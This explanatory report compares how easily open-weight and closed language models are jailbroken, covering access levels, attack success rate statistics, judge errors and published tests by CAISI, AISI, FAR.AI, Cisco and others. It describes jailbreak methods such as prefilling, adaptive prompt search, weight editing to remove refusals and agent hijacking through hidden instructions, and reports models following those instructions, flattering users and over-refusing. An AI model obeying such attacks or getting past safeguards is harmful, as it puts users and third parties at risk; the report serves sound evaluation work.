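# Safety robustness of open-weight and closed language models: how large the gap is and where it comes from

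## What is compared: downloadable weights and a hosted service

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples from 2026 include GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from its competitor DeepSeek. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API).

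Open-weight and closed models both usually refuse to help with, say, a cyberattack. Users can sometimes get round the refusal in either kind with a jailbreak, an input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Since 2023 testers have often found that jailbreaks work more easily on open-weight models than on the best closed ones. This finding matters more as open-weight models become more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

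A tester who sends the same prompts to an open-weight model and to a closed one is, however, comparing a file with a service.

### Refusals in the weights, safeguards on the server

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage, it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. The developer then trains it further, typically on example conversations in which harmful requests are refused, and with a scoring system that rewards some of the model's own replies over others. Each round adjusts the weights slightly to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. After enough rounds, the model is much more likely to begin a refusal than an answer when a request resembles the harmful examples.

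Safety training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them is usually still there. An attack only has to shift the probabilities back towards answering. Because the tendency is stored in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets it too. AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often easily reverse this kind of model-level safeguard.

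A closed product also includes safeguards outside the model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and jailbreak attempts. When they detect a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that aims to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

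Other protections control who gets access. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 describe a way for resellers to identify each end customer, so that Anthropic can ban one person without banning the whole reseller. Mythos 5.2, the November successor, is available only to organisations that have passed a verification programme. All of these are serving-side safeguards and are not in the weights, so someone who stole the Fable 5 weights would face only the model's trained refusals.

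The developer of an open-weight model could publish a classifier alongside it to act as a filter, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also cannot monitor use centrally or recall the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI reverted to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues record as having over three million downloads a month. Test results for a closed model may therefore be out of date within a week, because the developer may have fixed a vulnerability or loosened a filter since the test.

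The two categories overlap, because a company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can also put classifiers in front of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and warned that the same model might score differently behind a commercial API.

### What an attacker can reach

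Security researchers classify attacks by the access each attack needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) from white-box access (seeing the weights and internal activations, and being able to retrain the model), with many levels in between. Greater access generally includes the lesser kinds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute. A finer division is useful for judging jailbreak studies.

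| Level of access | What the attacker can do | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Write the request | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Write the standing instructions that precede the conversation | Yes | Usually through the API; not in a consumer app |
| Start of the response (prefill) | Write the first words of the reply, which the model then continues | Yes | On some models only |
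| Token probabilities | See how likely the model finds each possible next token | Yes, for every token | Partly, on some models |
| Fine-tuning interface | Upload examples on which the developer's servers train a private copy | Unnecessary, given the weights | From some developers |
| Full weights | Inspect, edit or retrain the model itself | Yes | No |

The controls available to users of closed models have been changing. Anthropic's API reference describes prefill as a way to constrain a response, and says that models without support for it return an error. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, both prefill and the settings that control random sampling can return errors, though they worked on its predecessor. The release notes list this as a compatibility problem for programmers, so it may not have been a safety measure, but it still removes a way to attack the model.

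OpenAI provides token probabilities in some cases but not others. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning turned off.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, while Google still sells fine-tuning for its Gemini models. OpenAI closed its platform to new organisations in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July, and it will accept no new training jobs from the remaining customers after 6 January 2027. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the customer's tuned model runs at an address on Google's cloud, so the customer can change the model's behaviour without holding its weights.

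Only the top rows of the table therefore allow a like-for-like test. If a study edits the weights of an open model but only prompts a closed one, the difference in results reflects both how well each developer trained its model and how much access it gave. The lower rows still have some relevance to closed models, because an attacker can use an open model to work out a prompt and then try it on a closed one.

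### The attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that counts as compliant. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version roughly like this:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

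Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is one request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, and $K$ is the number of tries allowed. The judge $J$, a person or more often a program, returns 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 if any of the $K$ tries succeeds. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the requests the model complied with at least once, however many attacks that took.

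An invented example shows how much room this leaves. A tester has one model and 100 requests, of which 80 are plainly harmful. The other 20 only sound improper, and the model always answers them fully. On each harmful request, a single try has a 5 per cent chance of producing a usable answer with attack A, 4 per cent with attack B and 3 per cent with attack C. Each of these tries has a further 10 per cent chance of producing a reply that neither refuses nor helps. All tries are independent.

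| What the tester does | Expected ASR |
|---|---|
| Attack A (the best of the three), one try, strict judge, 80 harmful requests | 5% |
| The same with ten tries | 40% |
| One try each of A, B and C, counting a request if any attack works | 12% |
| Attack A, one try, lenient judge that counts every reply without a refusal | 15% |
| Attack A, one try, strict judge, all 100 requests | 24% |
| Ten tries of each attack, lenient judge, all 100 requests | 99% |

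The model is the same in every row.

The jump from 5 to 40 per cent follows from the formula $1-(1-p)^K$, which gives the probability that at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds when each succeeds with probability $p$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) writes ASR@1 for a single try and ASR@N for $N$ tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a much stricter rule, under which an attack counts as successful only if every try works. This rule suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is reliable. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time would succeed in all of ten independent tries on only 35 per cent of requests.

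Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method on a Llama 2 chat model, against 31 per cent for a rival method. The paper's method had sampled 392 responses per request, while the rival had sampled only one. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that makes output very random, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

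A one-try ASR also does not determine the ten-try ASR. The invented example assumed that every harmful request was equally likely to succeed. If the model instead always complied with four of the eighty requests and never with the rest, its ASR would be 5 per cent after one try and still 5 per cent after ten. Two models can score the same on one measure and very differently on the other, which is a reason to report both.

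The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the number of tries does. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and sent them to three small open-weight models. The success rate was 96.0 per cent when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7 per cent when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

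Better judges exist, but they still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. In a set of replies that contained no outright refusals, about a third of the replies that one widely used judge counted as jailbreaks were failed attempts according to the human labels. The best of the six wrongly counted 3.9 per cent of the failed attempts in that set as jailbreaks.

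A constant error would do limited damage to a comparison between models. The trouble is that a judge may misread one model more than another. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that both truly give way half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80 per cent of the outputs of each. Because the errors fall differently, one system measures 46 per cent and the other 60. They cite a real case as well: judges often took a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Anyone comparing a Claude model with a Llama model on one automatic judge should want to see the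 judge's error rate for each.

The choice of requests also affects ASR. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment came from an earlier benchmark, and some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten "political activities" requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Any model that sensibly answers such requests gets a higher ASR.

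### Coverage and robustness

The twenty mild requests in the example illustrate the difference between coverage and robustness, which a single ASR does not capture. Coverage is the range of harmful requests a model refuses when asked directly, and robustness is whether those refusals survive an attack. A model can fail at one without failing at the other. Anthropic treats them as separate requirements for its own safeguards, which must be broad and must also withstand sustained attempts to bypass them.

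GLM-5.2 has a gap in what it refuses. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose, and it refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved working step by step as an agent towards an exploit for a software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated, and it refused none of them. These tasks required no jailbreak, so a jailbreak test would have missed the problem.

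Llama 2-7B, released in 2023, is the clearest case of robustness failing alone. It refused all 50 harmful requests when Nguyen and colleagues asked each once. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, the stricter of their judges found at least one compliant answer for half of the requests. In 2026, AISI found a milder form of this in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past those refusals.

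Which requests a model refuses also depends partly on its developer's policy. Developers disagree about which security or biology questions a model should refuse, and a developer whose model helps with exploit development may have intended it to. A low refusal rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence about how well safety training works. Studies that report compliance both with and without an attack let readers distinguish a permissive policy from weak safety training.

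### Two explanations and what each predicts

If a closed model is still harder to jailbreak in a fair test, with prompts only and the same number of tries and the same judge for both models, there are two possible explanations. One is that the developers of the best closed models have better training methods for making refusals stick, and the resulting resistance is in the weights. Other developers can learn such methods from publications or work them out for themselves, and use them in open releases. The other explanation is that the extra resistance comes from classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which stay with the developer's hosted service whatever anyone publishes.

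The two explanations predict different results when the developer turns the outer safeguards off. The bare closed model should remain well ahead of open-weight models of similar age if its advantage comes from training, and fall most of the way back to them if it comes from serving. Comparing results by request topic offers a further check, because the new classifiers on Fable 5 cover only a few fields. An advantage that also appeared outside those fields, on fraud or harassment for example, would point towards training.

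New open releases are the other test. If training explains the gap, they should become harder to jailbreak with prompts as the training methods spread, and soonest when the same company also builds strong closed models and already knows the methods. If serving explains it, they should improve little while the gap to closed products widens, and an open model should become much harder to jailbreak once a host puts good classifiers in front of it.

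Both sets of predictions concern attackers who can only send prompts. Under either explanation, the predictions would be different for someone with the weights, so CAISI calls its prompt-based results for open models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. A robust new open-weight release would show that training can make downloadable weights robust, but a fragile one would be harder to interpret, because its developer may have tried the best known methods and failed, or may never have tried them.

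## Comparing refusals under prompt attacks

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published an automatic method for finding jailbreaks. They used the weights of small open models to search for strings that made compliance more likely when added to the end of a harmful request. Many of these strings, which looked like gibberish, also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5 and, less often, GPT-4, though they mostly failed on Anthropic's Claude 2. Closed models evidently shared some weaknesses with open ones, and anyone with an open model could search for them. He and Li (2026) observe in *For Research Purpose Only* that many fixed attacks have since stopped working on the leading models.

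Early jailbreak studies were hard to compare because each used its own requests and its own judge. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, provided a common set of more than 500 harmful requests, 18 attack methods and a trained judge. HarmBench found that every model failed against at least one attack, though no single attack worked on all of them. Testers still use its requests, as Cisco did in its January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1.

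### Asking plainly, then under attack

A simple fair design sends every model the same requests twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and has one judge score both sets of replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, did this with eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They used 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate. The attacker could write a single prompt and had no second try. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is equivalent to

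$$\text{unsafe replies under attack (\%)}-\text{unsafe replies when asked plainly (\%)}$$

Unsafe replies rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to an average of 18.65 per cent across eleven attacks. The mean increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have been roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when asked plainly.

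A jailbreak can backfire in several ways. The model may recognise the disguise as an attack and refuse, or it may not understand the disguised request. The judge may also fail to decode a disguised answer. Maple and colleagues could not tell which of these had happened.

Their results by category show that better coverage does not always mean better robustness. Asked plainly, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56 per cent of requests about violent crime and 20.31 per cent of requests for sexual content. Under attack, the rates were nearly equal, at 16.67 and 17.67 per cent, so plain requests alone would have given a tester too favourable a view of the models' safety on violent crime.

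On a set of hand-labelled replies, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe replies at that rate on the benchmark, it would have reported at least 37.9 per cent of all replies as unsafe, but the overall figure under attack was half that. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark, perhaps because many of them were plain refusals.

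### DeepSeek against US models, September 2025

MLCommons tested no closed models, but CAISI did in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four from US companies (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

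CAISI compared models by country rather than by openness, and its US group includes OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. The 8 per cent pools gpt-oss with the closed models. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test and weighted the four US models equally, gpt-oss cannot have complied with more than 32 per cent of requests, even if the three closed models refused everything. The real figure was probably lower, since *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 12 per cent for US models. On either figure, gpt-oss was much closer to the closed models than to DeepSeek's.

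Ticong also writes that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights, so that the results reflect the models alone. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss but doubtful for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose developers have not released the weights. CAISI also accessed later OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Some of the closed models' resistance may therefore have come from server-side filters.

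The same evaluation covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow the hidden instructions. In one test, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts and the leading US model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Hijacking tests differ from refusal tests because the user has asked for nothing harmful and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. DeepSeek's models did badly on both, although a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

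### GLM-5.2 against US models, July 2026

Ten months later, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which it said was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The gap had narrowed in some areas but hardly changed in others.

| Test | How CAISI ran it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, first plainly, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | Refused most requests both ways |
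| Sensitive biology questions | Plainly and with public jailbreaks | Answered much more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |
| Public hijacking attacks | Best of 31 attacks for each model, across four malicious tasks and three hiding places (email, calendar event, document) | No attack succeeded |
| Automated hijacking attacks | A program developed attacks against each model over many rounds, on one task | Withstood more rounds than other open-weight models, fewer than US closed models |
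| Exploit development | Ten tasks of up to 300 messages each, with no malicious purpose stated | Never refused |

The cyber requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. CAISI measured whether the replies complied fully and what share of the keywords expected in a useful answer they contained. The keyword share helps identify cases where a model agrees to help but then provides nothing. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, in biology as well as cyber, which fits the negative gaps that Maple and colleagues found in other large open-weight models.

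Thirty requests is a small sample. One extra compliant reply changes the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points, and a model that complied 9.5 per cent of the time would still refuse all thirty requests in about one run out of twenty. The test is therefore too small to rank two models that both usually refuse, though it can distinguish a model like R1-0528 from one that usually refuses.

Choosing the most effective jailbreak for each model is fairer than using the same one for all, since a jailbreak designed for one developer's models may not work on another's. The result still depends on which jailbreaks are tested. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "moderately robust" based on thirty public attacks, and one outside that set might be much more effective.

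The larger problem for anyone asking about openness is that only the closed models were tested with added safeguards. In the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus as the public gets them, with serving-side safeguards on, including classifiers for particular fields where the developer had set them up. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without added safeguards, as someone who had downloaded them could.

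This comparison is the right one for predicting what an attacker would meet in practice, but it cannot show whose training is better. The biology result is especially hard to interpret because developers of closed models use dedicated classifiers for biology. CAISI measured capabilities using versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the serving-side safeguards off. Running the same biology questions on those versions would have helped show how much of the US models' lead came from training.

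### Why testers disagree about the same model

Two weeks before CAISI finished its assessment, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. Forum discussions are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks succeed. They also don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's less alarming results, since GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development when the request stated no criminal purpose. Hackers have no reason to state one, and a hacker who gets a working exploit by leaving out the motive may well call that an easy jailbreak, while CAISI counts it as a gap in coverage.

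The next leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had the same gap. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off those models' serving-side safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The published versions might have refused to start, so the test is evidence about K3's coverage but not about whether closed models refuse more.

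Disagreement about DeepSeek-V4-Pro is sharper and has a different cause. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks, each requiring a different level of access.

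| Attack | Access needed | Time spent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | User prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User and system prompts | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled safety assessment | User and system prompts, start of the response | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first attack is the most informative. Someone had written it for DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model. It needs only the user prompt, so a tester could try it on any closed model under the same conditions. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A jailbreak that works by confusing a model would be less dangerous because the answers would be worse.

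Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so their attacks faced any protection DeepSeek had added to its hosted service. Any such protection made little or no difference, which shows that hosting a model does not by itself provide good filters.

The same model showed a negative gap on the MLCommons benchmark. The two studies used different requests and judges, but much of the difference may arise because Maple and colleagues averaged over eleven attacks, while Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that worked. Suppose one attack always works on a model and the other ten never do. The average success rate is 9 per cent. If the model also gave unsafe replies to 11 per cent of plain requests, the benchmark would record it as safer under attack than without one, even though anyone who knew the one good attack could get whatever they asked for. An average measures how well a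 model resists typical jailbreaks, but the most effective jailbreak matters more when attackers can choose among them and find them on social media.

FAR.AI found the same contrast in Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests. Prefilling its answers with the same short text each time raised the rate to as much as 99.4 per cent. The prefill result is a fair measure of the open model's weakness, but it is not comparable with a prompt-only result for a closed model.

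### What plain-request surveys add

Some widely cited comparisons involve little or no attack. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, instructions on making explosives, and the addresses of a city's synagogues along with the nearest gun shops. A few gave a simple pretext, such as writing a research report. ADL's *The Safety Divide* combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score from 0 to 1, and concluded that open models' guardrails fall short.

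Its figures support this less clearly than the title suggests. The closed GPT-4o scored 0.94, and Microsoft's Phi-4, the best open model in the main results, scored 0.84. But the newer closed model, GPT-5, scored only 0.75, and 26 per cent of its replies contained harmful content, compared with none of GPT-4o's. OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.99, but ADL left it out of most of the results because it had refused nearly everything.

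ADL suggests that GPT-5 did worse because OpenAI had trained it to give partial, safe answers instead of flat refusals. Such answers would score worse because a program searched the replies for refusal phrases and for words such as "weapon" and "racist", so an answer explaining why a claim is racist could count against the model. ADL tried to correct for context, partly through human review, and describes the study as exploratory. The two closed models, both from OpenAI, scored on either side of Phi-4, so the survey is better evidence of differences in policy and scoring than of the effect of openness.

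CTC Sentinel (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the pilot of a benchmark that tests the major closed and open-weight models on terrorism-related requests. It calls the results generally poor and reports an almost complete absence of guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, whose weights have been edited to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. Because the edit is meant to make the models comply, their compliance shows what a determined user can do with downloadable weights, but not how well the original models resisted prompt attacks.

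### Closed models under automated attack

Automated attacks show that closed models are not safe from attackers who can only use prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three closed Anthropic models through an API, using 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was an open-weight Qwen language model with its refusals removed. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful.

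Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in only 0.17 per cent of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded much more often, as did a single persuasive rewording against one model.

| Requests | Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| All | One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
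| Cybersecurity | Adaptive search | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Crime and fraud | Adaptive search | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Hate, harassment and bias | Adaptive search | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the most vulnerable to persuasion attacks. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a stronger attacker would not easily explain why persuasion attacks improved so much more than search attacks, or why Fable 5.1 did better than its predecessor on child safety. A closed model can become less robust from one version to the next, and users cannot tell this from the version number.

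These rates depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Pooled over the two attacks in the table, 5.76 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. The figure would be 10.39 per cent if one judge were enough and 1.37 per cent if all five had to agree. Comparing 5.76 per cent directly with the 98 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore suggest too much precision, though none of these rules would close a gap of that size.

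Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 also has more than one source. Fable 5 returned empty replies to 44 per cent of the attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded at about the same rate against both models, 9.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. A tester who sees only the returned text cannot tell whether an empty reply came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

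Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, and attacks in that category rarely succeeded against either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also did well on crime and fraud, but Fable 5.1 lost nearly all of that advantage. This pattern is consistent with a server-side filter protecting against cybersecurity attacks and training, which changes with each version, protecting against crime and fraud. But Fable 5's classifiers also screen for jailbreak attempts in general, so they may have contributed to its better results on crime and fraud.

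The 8 per cent success rate also reflects a different kind of weakness from the one in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Franco's attacker worked on each request separately and usually failed, whereas FAR.AI's testers had one piece of text that worked on everything in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no such universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field. That is compatible with the 8 per cent rate for Opus 4.8, which means that an attacker will probably fail to get an answer to one particular harmful question but can still collect hundreds of harmful answers by trying several thousand questions.

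He and Li came closer to a reusable attack on closed models. In November 2026 they reported an average success rate of 80.7 per cent across GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with individual rates between 72 and 86 per cent. The attack needed no access to weights and no repeated tries, and a coding agent could write working versions of it for about three dollars each. He and Li took their requests from HarmBench and an older set, AdvBench, which are both public and less specialised than FAR.AI's weapons questions. Sonnet 4.5 is also older than the models Franco tested. Even so, the result rules out a simple division between closed models that resist prompt attacks and open models that do not.

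Open-weight models can also do better than closed ones on the same test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same software and judge for all of them. On average, the attacks succeeded in 29.5 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.1, a closed model, and 9.1 per cent against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Half the attacks never worked on gpt-oss-120b. The gap was narrower for the most effective attack on each model, which succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.1 and 82 per cent against gpt-oss-120b. Some of the open model's lead may come from refusing too much, as the smaller gpt-oss model did in ADL's survey. A model can score well on any of these tests by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, and a test made up only of harmful requests will not detect this.

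## The DeepSeek-R1 jailbreak tests of 2025 and how to read them

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 31 January researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had jailbroken R1 on all 50 harmful requests they tested. Cisco called this alarming, and news sites repeated the figure within days. The result is a good exercise in interpreting jailbreak tests because the team published its method and several other groups tested R1 at about the same time.

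### How the attack worked

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), from the same team, described the attack four days later in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. One language model writes 16 differently worded prompts for a single harmful request. A program then scores each prompt $P$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(P,y)=-\log \Pr(y_1,\dots,y_l \mid P)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_l$ are the opening tokens of a compliant answer. A lower loss means that the prompt has made compliance more likely. Another model compares the better and worse prompts and explains the difference, and the attacker uses that advice in the next round. Fifteen rounds give 240 prompts per request.

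Computing the loss requires token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. The team therefore ran the search on three small open-weight models, averaged their losses, and sent the resulting prompts to the target. They attacked R1 in the same way even though its weights were available. In this respect the test was fairer than many, because the attacker could only send prompts to each model in the comparison.

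The target model ran at temperature 0, so it always picked its most likely next token. This makes replies more repeatable, but the attacker could still try several prompts for each request, and a request counted as jailbroken if any of them worked. When Sabbaghi and colleagues sent GPT-4o only one prompt per request, they succeeded on 28 to 42 per cent of requests, depending on which small model had guided the search. Sending all the prompts raised this to between 78 and 94 per cent.

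### What fifty requests can show

Cisco published its scores as a chart. The paper confirms the figures for GPT-4o (86 per cent) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (64 per cent). Some press reports mixed these up. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, for example, gave 86 per cent for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist.

With only 50 requests, each score is a rough estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For $k$ successes in $n$ requests, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

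$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

For 50 out of 50, the first equation reduces to $p_L^{50}=0.025$, so the lower limit is 92.9 per cent. The upper limit is 100 per cent.

| Model | Weights | Jailbroken, of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 48 | 96% | 86.3–99.5% |
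| GPT-4o | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 32 | 64% | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 | 36% | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview, Cisco's figure | Closed | 13 | 26% | 14.6–40.3% |
| o1-preview, the paper's figure | Closed | 28 | 56% | 41.3–70.0% |

The sample is too small to show that R1 was worse than Llama. Assuming both models faced the same 50 requests, they differed on only two, and Llama resisted both. If the models were equally robust, the same model would resist both by chance half the time. A tester would need about 150 requests, enough to expect six differences, to show that a model with a 100 per cent attack success rate is less robust than one with a 96 per cent rate.

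GPT-4o resisted seven requests and R1 resisted none. If the two were equally robust, the chance that all seven came from the same model would be 1 in 64, so the difference is probably real, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. R1's gap to Gemini, Claude and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance. The sample is too small to show whether Claude, at 36 per cent, really differs from o1-preview, at 26 per cent.

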